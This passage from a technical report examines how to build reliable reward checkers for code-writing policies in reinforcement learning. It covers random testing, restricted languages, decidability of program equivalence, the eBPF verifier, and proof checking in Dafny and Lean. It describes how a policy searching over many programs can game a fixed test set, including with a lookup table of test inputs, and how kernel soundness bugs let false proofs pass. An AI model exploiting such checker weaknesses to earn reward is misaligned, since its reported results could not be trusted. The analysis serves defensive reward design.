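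| Clears the lowest 1 bit, gives up after 20 passes | 5.5% | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `count_32` with the short mask | 0.003% | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts 87% of the time |
| `count_64` | none | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

### When the policy searches over many programs

The 99% figure holds for a program written before the test inputs are drawn. In training, the policy writes thousands of programs and adapts to the results. Suppose it writes 1,000 programs, each wrong on a different 0.1% of inputs, and the checker runs them all on the same 4,603 tests. About ten pass by luck, and training on those tests then makes the policy more likely to write those ten.

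If each of K programs fails on at least a fraction ε of inputs, testing them on about ln(K/δ)/ε random inputs keeps the chance that any of them passes every test at or below δ. For a million programs, with ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, that is about 18,400 inputs, only four times as many as for one program.

Nobody knows in advance which programs a policy will write, but Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a bound that needs no such list. Fix a probability p(f) for every program f before drawing N inputs. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that passes all N tests satisfies

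error rate of f ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N

The bound holds for all programs at once, so it doesn't matter how the policy searches. The untrained model's probabilities could serve as p. A program that the model gave probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ would need about 143,000 test inputs for the same 0.1% bound at 99% confidence. The bound is rightly useless for a lookup table of the test inputs. The table must contain nearly 100,000 random bits, so its probability under p is normally so small that the bound is far above 100%.

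A simpler defence is to draw fresh inputs for each submission after the policy has written it. The program then can't depend on the inputs, and the calculation for a single program applies again however long training lasts. With 4,603 fresh inputs, a program with an error rate of 0.1% earns an average reward of 0.01 and a correct one earns 1. With a fixed list, both might earn 1 every time. The advantage shrinks for rarer errors. The short-mask program still averages 0.87, and a program that is wrong on a single input averages 0.999999, which is almost indistinguishable from 1 in training.

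Even when programs are tested on fresh inputs, most of those accepted can be wrong. If one submission in a thousand is correct and each of the others fails on 0.1% of inputs, then after a test on 4,603 fresh inputs, an average of about ten wrong programs pass for every correct one. Running the accepted programs on another 4,603 fresh inputs reduces that average to about 0.1 wrong programs per correct one.

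Each new test input needs an expected output. A reference program can supply these with little effort, but a person has to work them out one at a time. To reduce the number a person must supply, Chan and Cotterell have a language model propose many candidate programs, then ask for outputs only on inputs where the likely candidates disagree. On a benchmark where an agent must recover a hidden program from examples, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points and used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

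### Inputs larger than the checked width

Enumeration can establish in seconds that `count_32` is correct on every 32-bit integer. It undercounts every integer from 2³² up, because its masks discard everything above the lowest 32 bits. On 2³², for example, it returns 0 instead of 1. An exact checker for 32-bit inputs correctly accepts `count_32`, but on the original task that would be a false acceptance.

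Checking more widths still does not establish correctness at the unchecked widths, as `count_64` and `late_error` show. Alive2 has the same limitation because it checks only one width at a time.

Covering every width at once requires treating the width as an unknown. Liao and colleagues did this for 30 valid loop-free rewrites by having a language model complete proofs in Lean, a language whose small core program checks each step. All 30 proofs were completed, in about 12 minutes each on average. The earlier proof for `count_ones` also covers every width, because it never mentions how many bits the input has.

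## Typed, terminating and other restricted languages

Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, so a designer can try to escape it by limiting the language the policy writes in. People often suggest "typed" languages, which differ widely in what they guarantee. Java, Rust and Haskell have types that exclude certain errors. Some stricter languages also force every program to halt. In others, a type can state the whole specification, and a program passes the type check only if it contains a proof of correctness. Neither ordinary types nor guaranteed halting makes correctness decidable.

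### Ordinary type systems

A type checker reads a program's text and rejects it if the types don't fit together, for example if the program multiplies a number by a list. Rust's type system also rules out most memory errors, such as using memory that the program has already freed. But *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) points out that even in Haskell, the type "integer" guarantees only that the result will be an integer if evaluation succeeds. Evaluation may instead run forever or stop with an error.

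Anyone can write an interpreter for M in ordinary well-typed Java, Rust or Haskell, so `t`, which runs M before counting, passes the type check whether or not M halts. The proof of Rice's theorem for bit counters therefore works unchanged for these languages.

A type check can still be a useful part of a reward. It is fast, covers all inputs at once, and is sound for the errors it targets, as long as submissions avoid escape hatches such as Rust's `unsafe` blocks. It isn't complete even for those errors, since many type checkers reject a program that returns a number in one branch and text in another, even if the second branch can never run. A type check would be nearly useless as the only reward, because `count_ones`, `count_64` and a function that always returns 0 all have the same type.

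### Languages in which every program halts

Turner proposed a small functional language with three rules that together guarantee halting:

- Every built-in operation must return a value for every input, so 0 / 0 is 0.
- A data type may not contain functions that take that same type as input.
- A function may call itself only on a part of its own argument.

The rule about data types is the least obvious. Suppose every value of type `silly` has the form `Silly g`, where g is a function from `silly` to numbers. Define f by f(Silly g) = g(Silly g). Then f(Silly f) evaluates to f(Silly f) forever, although f never calls itself by name.

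The rule about recursion excludes a direct translation of `count_ones`. The language builds each number from the one before, so n − 1 is a part of n but n / 2 is not. Turner meets the same problem with fast exponentiation and solves it with a built-in function that turns a number into its list of bits. Bit counting then takes three lines:

```
ones Nil       = 0
ones (On : y)  = 1 + ones y
ones (Off : y) = ones y
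```

Here `y` is the rest of the list, which is a part of the argument, so the compiler can see that the recursion ends.

Correctness is still undecidable, because Turner's language can express `late_error`, which simulates M for only a limited number of steps and is correct exactly when M never halts.

### Where LOOP programs become undecidable

The LOOP language shows most clearly how weak a terminating language must be before equivalence becomes decidable. Meyer and Ritchie introduced it in *The complexity of loop programs* in 1967. LOOP stores non-negative integers in registers and has five instructions: `X = Y`, `X = X + 1`, `X = 0`, `LOOP X` and `END`. `LOOP X` repeats the code up to its matching `END` as many times as the value X has on entry, and changing X inside the loop doesn't change the number of passes. Every LOOP program therefore halts. Python restricted to integer arithmetic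 and `for` loops over `range(k)`, with no `while` and no recursion, behaves in much the same way.

Here is a bit counter in LOOP, with several instructions on some lines:

```
T = 0
LOOP N
    H = 0;  K = 0
    V = T;  V = V + 1
    LOOP N
        Z = H;  Z = Z + 1;  H = K;  K = Z
        Z = T;  T = V;  V = Z
    END
    N = H
END
```

The first line of the inner loop leaves half of N, rounded down, in H. The second line swaps T with T + 1 on every pass, so T ends up one higher if N is odd. The outer loop then continues with the halved N. For an input of 13, N goes through 6, 3, 1, 0 and T through 1, 1, 2, 3, as in `count_ones`.

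This program nests its loops two deep, and no program with a nesting depth of 1 can count bits. At depth 1, a loop body contains only assignments, so each pass sets a register either to a constant or to some register's old value plus a constant. Since there are finitely many registers, repeating the pass soon settles into a cycle in which values grow by fixed amounts. For large inputs with the same remainder modulo some fixed number, the output is therefore a straight line in n. The bit count takes arbitrarily large values, so at least one of these lines would have to rise. Any rising line eventually exceeds the number of binary digits in n, but the bit count never does.

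The same regularity makes equivalence decidable at depth 1, because two such programs agree everywhere if they agree on enough small inputs and follow the same lines on larger inputs. Tsichritzis (1970), in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, proved decidability at depth 1, including for programs with several inputs, and undecidability at depth 2. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, describe the depth-1 problem as NP-complete. By the usual modern convention, that term applies to deciding whether two programs differ, which makes equivalence coNP-complete.

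Polynomial equations give a short proof of undecidability at depth 2. Two nested loops can multiply x by y by adding 1 to a register x · y times. A depth-2 program can therefore take one input per unknown, compute both sides of a polynomial equation, and return 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This program is equivalent to one that always returns 0 exactly when the equation has no solution in non-negative integers, which no algorithm can decide in general. Similarly, a depth-2 program can unpack n into values for the unknowns and return the bit count of n, plus 1 if the equation holds. It counts bits correctly for every n exactly when the equation has no solution, so no exact checker exists even for depth-2 bit counters.

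Whether equivalence is decidable depends on the basic instructions as well as the depth of loop nesting. At depth 1, it remains decidable when the language gains an instruction that subtracts 1, but becomes undecidable when the language also gains an instruction that adds one register to another, because a single loop can then multiply.

Meyer and Ritchie also show that a guarantee of halting implies little about speed. Their bounding theorem gives a limit on running time that can be computed from the program's text. For a depth-2 program with k instructions, the limit is a tower of k twos with the largest input at the top. The bit counter above has 17 instructions, counting each `LOOP` and `END`, so its limit is a tower of 17 twos with n at the top. It actually executes fewer than 19n + 1 assignments for any positive n. Even 19n is slow, because it doubles with each extra binary digit, while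 `count_ones` needs only one pass per digit. Meyer and Ritchie remark that at high nesting depths a program "might just as well contain an infinite loop". A code reward for a terminating language would therefore still need a time limit.

They prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a program with a nesting depth of 3 or more runs within the time bounds for programs one level shallower. But programs of depth 2 can already compute every function that is computable in time bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height, which includes practically anything people run. A designer who restricts the policy to depth 2 therefore loses few useful functions but still doesn't get an exact checker.

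### Programs whose only data are truth values

Undecidability does not require unbounded integers. PCF is a small functional language that theorists use as a model of languages like Haskell. In 2001 Ralph Loader proved that equivalence is undecidable for a version of PCF in which every program halts and the only basic values are true, false and an error value. *The Undecidability of Contextual Equivalence on PCF2* (Brenner, 2024) explains Loader's proof.

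A function from truth values to truth values has only finitely many inputs to try, so the difficulty in deciding equivalence comes from functions that take other functions as arguments. Two pieces of code count as equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the result of any larger program that returns a truth value. Equivalent pieces may therefore differ on an argument that no program can supply.

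A standard example of such an argument is "parallel or", which returns true if either of its inputs is true, even when the other is an error. A PCF program has to evaluate one input first, and if that input is an error, so is the result. No PCF program can therefore compute parallel or, so two functions that differ only when they receive it are equivalent. Each type of argument has finitely many input-output tables, so an algorithm that could tell which tables are programmable could decide equivalence by trying all the programmable ones. Loader's theorem implies that no such algorithm exists. His proof encodes the string rewriting problem of whether a set of replacement rules can turn one string into another, which is undecidable. Brenner reorganised the long and technical proof into four steps and checked three of them in the Coq proof assistant.

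Loader's result would not directly affect a bit counter, which takes numbers rather than functions, but it matters for tasks such as "write a sorting function that takes the comparison rule as an argument".

An easier question about the same kind of language is reachability, which asks whether a program can ever arrive at a given point, such as an error. *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (2025) notes that reachability is decidable for finitary PCF and that fully automatic verification tools rely on this. Small additions such as exceptions or references (variables that a program can overwrite) often make reachability undecidable too.

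### Languages with decidable equivalence

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the input at the end. An algorithm can compare two deterministic automata with m and n states by running them side by side and recording each pair of states they can reach together. There are at most m · n pairs, and the automata are equivalent if the two states in every reachable pair either both accept or both reject. A refinement of this method takes almost linear time. If the automata are nondeterministic, meaning they may have several possible moves at a step, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It can be solved with polynomial memory, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

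An automaton can test whether a number has exactly three 1 bits, but it can't count without limit, because with k states, at least two of the totals from 0 to k must share a state. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* (matklad, 2024) uses the same idea to show that no automaton can check whether a 1 has equally many 0s on both sides. If the string is long enough, the automaton passes through some state twice while reading the 0s on one side. Repeating the stretch between those two visits makes the sides unequal, but the automaton still answers yes.

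But if the automaton can also write output, it can count bits in tally form by writing one mark for each 1 it reads. Equivalence is still decidable for deterministic machines of this kind, so an exact checker for bit counting over all non-negative integers exists for this language, although the language is too restricted to write the total in ordinary binary.

Equivalence is also decidable, though coNP-complete, for loop-free code on fixed-width integers, such as `count_32`. Such code can't process inputs of unlimited size.

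Conjunctive database queries look up rows in tables and combine the conditions with "and" only. Let parent(a, b) mean that the database lists b as a parent of a, and compare two queries that look for people x:

- Q₁: parent(x, y) and parent(y, z)
- Q₂: parent(x, y) and parent(y, z) and parent(x, w)

Q₁ and Q₂ both return everyone with a recorded grandparent. The proof replaces w by y in Q₂. Each of Q₂'s conditions then appears in Q₁, so every answer to Q₁ is also an answer to Q₂. The opposite direction needs no replacement. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that two conjunctive queries are equivalent exactly when such replacements exist in both directions, and that deciding this is NP-complete.

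A reward for database code can't simply use this test. SQL normally keeps duplicate rows, and Q₂ lists a person twice as often as Q₁ if the database has both of that person's parents. Conjunctive queries also can't express "has no children" or "is an ancestor at any distance", and equivalence is undecidable for queries with unrestricted negation.

The simply typed lambda calculus has functions, function application and simple types, but no recursion. Every term reduces to a unique final form, so one can decide whether two terms are equal under the calculus's rules by reducing both and comparing the results. But Richard Statman proved in 1979 that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to decide equality, so no depth-2 LOOP program can solve the problem.

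Two terms can also give the same outputs without being equal under the rules. For example, one term might return n, while another checks whether n is zero and returns 0 if so and n otherwise. They agree on every number but have different final forms, so a checker that compared final forms would be sound but would reject some correct programs. The language is also weak. With the standard representation of numbers, its functions of one number are polynomials, except possibly at zero. This rules out bit counting unless the input is a string of bits.

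### Testing arithmetic formulas at random points

Random testing usually gives no protection against rare errors. Polynomials (formulas built from inputs and constants with addition, subtraction and multiplication) are an exception, because two different polynomials can agree at only a small share of points.

Let D be the difference between a submitted formula and the reference, and suppose that D is not the zero polynomial and has degree at most d. Draw each input independently and uniformly from a finite set S of integers. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma says that

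Pr[D = 0] ≤ d / |S|

With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For more variables, the proof removes one at a time. Let k be the highest power of x₁ in D, and let C be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies it. C has degree at most d − k, so by the previous case it is zero with probability at most (d − k) / |S|. If C is not zero at the chosen values, D becomes a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, which is zero with probability at most k / |S|. The two bounds add up to d / |S|.

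Suppose the reference is (x + y)³ and the policy submits x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² + y², with the wrong last exponent. The difference is y³ − y², which is zero only when y is 0 or 1, so a hand-written test suite consisting of the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) would accept the wrong formula. If S contains the integers from 0 to 999,999, one random test misses the error with probability two in a million, and the lemma gives an upper bound of three in a million. Two independent tests lower that bound to about one in 10¹¹, and a correct formula always passes.

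The bound holds for every formula of degree at most d that the policy fixes before the checker draws the inputs. If the checker draws fresh inputs for each submission, training cannot find a wrong formula of this kind whose average reward exceeds d / |S|. If the test points a₁, a₂, … were fixed, the policy could add (x − a₁)(x − a₂)… to a correct formula, and the resulting wrong formula would pass every time.

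The checker needs an upper limit on the degree, which it can get by counting multiplications, because a program with k of them has degree at most 2ᵏ. With 40 multiplications the degree can exceed a trillion, and S has to be much larger than that. The numbers can then become enormous, so implementations usually calculate modulo a large random prime, which adds a small further chance of error. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is unsuitable because it wraps around at 2⁶⁴. In it, the polynomial 2⁶³ · x has degree 1 but equals zero for every even x, so a formula that was off by that amount would pass half of all random tests.

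Bit-level code gets no such protection. The formula b₀ + b₁ + … + b₃₁ + b₀b₁…b₃₁, where each b is one bit of the input, correctly counts the 1s unless all 32 bits are 1. Its degree is 32 and each b can take only two values, so the lemma limits the probability of missing the error to 32 / 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Drawing the b's from a million integers would expose the error, but it would also reject a formula that uses b₀² in place of b₀, which is correct for bits because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

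### How much longer programs become

A function may need a far longer program in a restricted language than in a general-purpose one. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for terminating languages there is no computable limit on how much longer. Robert Harper's *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) states the result this way: for any blow-up factor, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, there is a function whose shortest program in the terminating language is longer by that factor than its shortest program in a general-purpose language.

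Let L be a terminating language that can express every constant, and let f be any increasing computable function. For any number k, a Python program can run every L program of at most f(k) characters on the input 0 and return the largest result plus one. This program halts because every L program does. It always returns the same constant, which L can express, but no L program of f(k) characters or fewer returns a number that large on the input 0. Only the digits of k in the Python program's text change with k, so for large k the program is shorter than k characters. Python then needs fewer than k characters for a function that takes L more than f(k).

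Harper explains that a program in a terminating language must include the proof of its own termination, while in a general-purpose language the programmer can leave that proof out of the code. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) gives an example from logic, in which a very short program searches through all provable formulas for one of a certain form. The proof that the search ends is separate from the program, so it doesn't make the program longer.

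Similar increases in size occur in much weaker formalisms. Beigel and Gasarch's *On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* collects the known results. Converting a nondeterministic automaton with n states into a deterministic one can require 2ⁿ states. The increase can be even larger for context-free grammars, the rules that describe the nesting of brackets in code. When a finite automaton can recognise the same strings as a grammar, no computable function of the grammar's size limits the number of states it needs, even for finite sets of strings.

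Blum's theorem proves that such functions exist, but not that programmers often need them. Turner estimated from personal experience that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit the recursion rule, and conjectured that the rest can be made to fit it without becoming slower. Quicksort does not fit, for instance, but a tree-based sort that makes the same comparisons does. Turner also mentions that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is awkward to write naturally. Whenever a programmer can compute a limit on the number of steps, a crude general method is to pass that limit as an extra argument and count it down on each call. The restriction therefore usually seems to require no more than some rewriting, with an enormous blow-up only in unusual cases.

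Any given terminating language rules out some software. LOOP can't compute the Ackermann function, a standard example of extremely fast growth, though Turner's language can because its functions may take other functions as arguments. A terminating language also can't express its own interpreter. Suppose `run(p, n)` gave the result of program number p on input n, and let d(n) = `run(n, n)` + 1. If d is program number k, then d(k) = d(k) + 1, which is impossible when every program halts. Andrej (2016), on the blog *Mathematics and Computation*, notes that this argument requires programs to be coded as numbers or something similar, such as syntax trees, and fails for some more exotic encodings. Turner notes that nothing prevents a compiler for the language from being written in the language itself, and that a stronger terminating language can interpret a weaker one.

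A terminating language cannot express a Python interpreter either, in this case because Python programs may run forever. Web servers and operating systems should also never stop, but they can be written using Turner's separate kind of data for endless streams. A server becomes a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses, and the rules require it to produce each response in finite time.

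### A restriction in use: Linux eBPF

Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or record what the system is doing. These programs use a simple instruction set called eBPF. A program that crashed or looped forever inside the kernel could bring down the whole machine, so Linux checks each one with a verifier before running it. Despite its name, the verifier doesn't check formal proofs.

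The eBPF checker requires that a program never read a register before setting it, never access memory outside the areas it may use, and call only permitted kernel functions with arguments of the right type. The program must also halt, which until 2019 meant that it could not contain loops. Since then Linux has accepted loops that the checker can follow to the end, within a total of one million simulated instructions. The checker does not test whether the output is right, so a program meant to count bits passes even if it always returns 0.

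The checker doesn't know a program's inputs, so it simulates the program's paths and tracks a range of possible values for each register. In a 64-bit version of `count_ones`, each shift halves the upper limit on n. After 64 passes, n can only be 0, so the checker can verify that the loop ends.

The loop that clears the lowest 1 bit with `n &= n - 1` also needs at most 64 passes, but the checker can't derive this bound from the ranges it tracks. For an "and" of two unknown values, it takes the smaller of their upper limits. The limit on n − 1 is one less than the limit on n, so the limit falls by one per pass instead of halving. The simulation would use up its million instructions long before the limit reached zero, and the checker would reject a safe program. The programmer can fix this with a loop counter that stops at 64. Compilers cause similar rejections when they produce code that tests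 one copy of a value and then uses another, because the checker may not connect the two.

An accepted program can still be slow. Linux later added a function that repeats a piece of code up to 2²³ (about 8 million) times. Two nested calls to it allow 2⁴⁶ passes, which would take almost 20 hours at a billion passes per second.

The checker has also accepted unsafe programs. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited an error in how it tracked ranges for 32-bit operations. The checker treated a register's value as safe when it was not, which let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Restricting the language simplified the checker's task but did not ensure that its code was correct, and people who profit from such errors look for them.

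In the table, "cost" means both the difficulty of checking and what the language gives up.

| Language | Does every program halt? | Equivalence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, Rust, Haskell | no | undecidable | some safe programs fail the type check |
| Turner's total language | yes | undecidable | some rewriting; no interpreter for itself |
| LOOP, depth 2 or more | yes | undecidable | no Ackermann function; some programs become far longer |
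| LOOP, depth 1 | yes | decidable, coNP-complete | can't count bits |
| Loader's version of PCF | yes | undecidable | no numbers as basic data |
| Deterministic finite automata | yes | decidable in almost linear time | no unlimited counting |
| Loop-free fixed-width code | yes | decidable, coNP-complete | no inputs of unlimited size |
| Conjunctive queries, ignoring duplicates | yes | decidable, NP-complete | no negation, counting or unlimited chains |
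| Simply typed lambda calculus | yes | equality under its rules is decidable, but beyond any fixed tower of exponentials | very few functions on numbers |
| Arithmetic formulas | yes | fast random test with a known error bound | no comparisons, branches or bit operations |
| eBPF, without storage shared between runs | yes, once accepted | decidable in principle, often too slow | rejects some safe programs |

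## Accepting only programs that come with a proof

Linux analyses each eBPF program itself and rejects any it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that whoever writes a program also supply a formal proof that it obeys a published rule. The computer that receives the program then only has to check the proof.

The receiving computer reads the program and computes a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the rule. It then checks that the attached text is a valid proof of that formula, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes and the old proof will normally be invalid. If the proof is still valid for the new formula, the altered program obeys the rule too. Necula's rules concerned safety, such as never touching forbidden memory. One of his test cases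 was filtering network packets, which eBPF programs do today.

A code reward can work the same way, with correctness as the rule. The policy submits a program in a general-purpose language and a proof that the program meets the specification. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking the proof, because whether a text is a valid proof that a given program meets a given specification is a property of the text. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so an algorithm can check every step.

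The program `t` runs M and then counts bits, so an exact checker would have to determine whether M halts. A proof checker only has to verify the proof that the policy submits with `t`. If M halts, a record of its run is the main part of a proof that `t` is correct. If M runs forever, `t` is wrong, and a sound proof system contains no proof that it is correct. The checker therefore accepts only correct programs, so the expected reward is still a lower bound on the share of correct programs.

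### How a verifier turns a loop into formulas

Dafny, a programming language that Rustan Leino designed at Microsoft Research, has a built-in verifier. Here is the bit counter in Dafny, where `nat` means a non-negative integer of any size:

```
function Bits(n: nat): nat {
  if n == 0 then 0 else n % 2 + Bits(n / 2)
}

method CountOnes(x: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == Bits(x)                  // specification
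{
  var n := x;
  total := 0;
  while n > 0
    invariant total + Bits(n) == Bits(x)    // proof annotation
    decreases n                             // proof annotation
  {
    total := total + n % 2;
    n := n / 2;
  }
}
```

The invariant is the running-total fact that proved `count_ones` correct at the start of the report. The verifier neither runs the loop nor unrolls it. It discards everything it knew about `n` and `total`, the variables that the loop changes, and keeps only the invariant. It then has to prove several formulas, called proof obligations. The main ones are these:

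| What must hold | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant is true before the loop | 0 + Bits(x) = Bits(x) | arithmetic |
| Each pass preserves it | if n > 0 and total + Bits(n) = Bits(x), then total + n % 2 + Bits(n / 2) = Bits(x) | definition of Bits |
| The result is right after the loop | if n = 0 and total + Bits(n) = Bits(x), then total = Bits(x) | Bits(0) = 0 |
| The loop ends | if n > 0, then 0 ≤ n / 2 < n | arithmetic |

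To get the formula for one pass through the loop, the verifier starts from what must be true afterwards, total + Bits(n) = Bits(x), and works backwards through the body. The last line sets n to n / 2, so the verifier replaces n with n / 2 in the formula. The line before adds n % 2 to total, so it replaces total with total + n % 2.

It then asks an SMT solver for values that break the formula:

n > 0, total + Bits(n) = Bits(x), total + n % 2 + Bits(n / 2) ≠ Bits(x)

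For positive n, Bits(n) is n % 2 + Bits(n / 2) by definition. Substituting this into the equation contradicts the inequality. No such values exist, so the obligation holds for integers of every length. Larger programs have other obligations. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* also lists conditions that must hold wherever one method calls another, and safety conditions such as staying within the bounds of an array.

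A Dafny version of `count_64` could use the same invariant, and every pass would preserve it. But its loop stops after 64 passes whether or not n is zero, so the proof obligation about the result fails. For example, on the input 2⁶⁴ the loop ends with n = 1 and total = 0.

The obligation about the result also fails if someone deletes the invariant from `CountOnes`. The verifier can then assume only that n is 0 after the loop, and the solver can return n = 0, total = 5 and x = 1 as a counterexample. The program never reaches that state, but the remaining annotations don't exclude it. A false invariant doesn't help either. An invariant of total = Bits(x) would prove the result, but it isn't true before the loop starts.

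Some programs need no annotations. The same paper uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, on SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks whose Python programs model fixes to real projects. For 243 of the tasks, Nagini can prove the reference program correct from the code and the specification alone.

### When the solver gives up

The body of the paper describes a program verifier accurately, as a tool that either certifies a program or reports the obligations it could not prove. The abstract's claim that a verifier "decides whether a program satisfies a formal specification for all inputs" is too strong. Whole-number arithmetic with multiplication is undecidable, so no solver can settle every obligation, and real solvers stop at a time limit long before they exhaust their search.

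Cousot and colleagues define a verifier as returning "true" or "don't know", which fits Dafny well. Dafny can't return "false", because even a counterexample from the solver may only mean that an invariant is missing. A rejected program may therefore be correct but lack a proof that Dafny accepts.

As with equivalence checks, the reward must treat a "don't know" result as a rejection, so that a policy gains nothing from code the solver can't analyse. This will reject some correct programs. Dafny can at least make the verdict repeatable by limiting the solver's step count instead of its running time.

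### Lean and its kernel

Lean, which is a programming language and a proof assistant, requires a complete proof. One way to state the bit-counting result in Lean is to write the loop as a recursive function loop(n, t), which returns t if n is 0 and otherwise calls loop(n / 2, t + n % 2). The theorem is that loop(n, t) = t + Bits(n) for all n and t.

The proof is by induction on n. If n is 0, both sides are t. Otherwise, assuming the theorem for the smaller number n / 2,

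loop(n, t) = loop(n / 2, t + n % 2) = t + n % 2 + Bits(n / 2) = t + Bits(n)

With t = 0, the function returns the number of 1 bits in n.

People and models rarely write such proofs out in full. They use commands that search for steps, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator turns the result into a proof in a minimal language. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks that proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who only needs to know whether the accounts add up. If a bug in the elaborator produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it. Dafny normally has no such second check, so the correctness of its result depends on the code that generates the proof obligations and on the whole solver.

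Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a trade-off between solvers and proof assistants. Solvers make proofs faster to write but limit what the proofs can express, while proof assistants allow a wider range of reasoning but take more work. Published verification projects often have 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code.

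Lean's kernel can also fail to check a valid proof. A step in a Lean proof may state only that two expressions compute to the same value, leaving the kernel to do the computation. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that the equality behind such steps is undecidable in general, so a kernel can fail on a valid step or run for too long. A reward based on Lean so needs a limit too, and a proof that exceeds it has to count as rejected.

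### A correct program that has no proof

Let S be the proof system that the checker uses, and number all the possible proofs in S. Consider this bit counter:

```python
def wary_count(n):
    for i in range(n):
        if proves_contradiction(i):     # proof number i is a valid proof of 0 = 1
            return count_ones(n) + 1    # wrong
    return count_ones(n)                # right
```

The program always halts, because checking n proofs takes finite time. It returns a wrong count only if one of the first n proofs is a valid proof of a contradiction. So it is correct exactly when S is consistent, meaning S proves no contradiction.

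The argument in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside S, so if S could prove `wary_count` correct, it could also prove its own consistency. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, no consistent system with checkable proofs and basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So if S is consistent, `wary_count` is correct, but S cannot prove that it is.

The checker still rejects some correct programs when the specification includes a time limit. If `wary_count` examines only as many proofs as n has binary digits, it is fast, and S still can't prove it correct. Adding "S is consistent" to S as an axiom gives a stronger system that proves `wary_count` correct in a few lines, but the same construction applied to the stronger system gives a new version of `wary_count` that the stronger system can't prove correct.

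This doesn't have to matter for a code reward, because the policy chooses which program to write. `wary_count` and `count_ones` compute the same function, and `count_ones` has a short proof. A checker that requires proofs rejects some correct programs, but a task is still solvable as long as at least one correct program for it has a proof.

There is always a program that S can prove correct when the specification is a reference program that S can prove to halt, since the policy can submit the reference program itself. Suppose instead that the specification is a condition that an algorithm can test for any input and output, and that S can prove the test always halts. A program can then try every possible output until it finds a permitted one. S can prove this program correct if it can prove that every allowed input has a permitted output. If S can't prove that, it can't prove any program correct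 for the task, because a proof that a program is correct would also prove that every allowed input has a permitted output.

At present, a proof-based reward would be zero for every program submitted for some ordinary-looking exercises, such as "given an even number above 2, return two primes that add up to it". Probably every programmer would write a simple search, which is correct if Goldbach's conjecture is true. But proving any program correct for this task would also prove the conjecture. The designer can repair the task by asking for two primes if they exist and a message otherwise. The search can then be proved correct without settling the conjecture, because it ends either way.

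Goldbach's conjecture may still have a proof, but Goodstein sequences give a task where a particular proof system is known to fail. To form one, write n as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 by 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Every such sequence reaches zero, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that this has no proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. So no program that lists the sequence down to zero for every n has a correctness proof in Peano arithmetic. Such a program does have one in Lean, whose logic is much stronger.

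Trying every output is slow, so a time limit can bring the problem back. In 1976 Gary Miller published a primality test that runs in time polynomial in the number of digits, but his proof that it never errs assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Most experts believed the test was correct, but nobody could have supplied a proved program for "decide primality, without randomness, in polynomial time" until Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found another test in 2002.

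A proof can also exist but be too long to write. No computable function of the program bounds the length of the shortest proof. If one did, we could decide whether M halts by checking every proof about `t` up to that length. For everyday tasks, though, the policy can usually pick a program that is easy to reason about, and its ability to write proofs is the more pressing limit.

### The trusted base

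An accepted proof shows that a program is correct only if several other things, together called the trusted base, are right. The specification has to match what was wanted. The checker has to compare the theorem with that specification and reject added assumptions, since both Dafny and Lean let an author assume a statement without proving it. The logic has to be consistent, the kernel has to implement it correctly, and the compiler and computer used to run the kernel have to work. The proof also has to be about the program that people will run. The Dafny proof above concerns integers of unlimited size, so it does not cover a translation into C that stores n in 64 bits.

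A bug in the kernel can make it accept a proof of any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the bug lets someone prove 0 = 1, the kernel will also accept a proof that `count_64` is correct. Lean had few known bugs of this kind until the summer of 2026, when people began to search for them with AI. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it requires running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, which Lean already treated as unsafe. The bug did not affect comparator, a tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

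The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug worked even against comparator, as Lean's developers acknowledged. In September they reported fixes for three soundness problems that AI adversarial testing had found.

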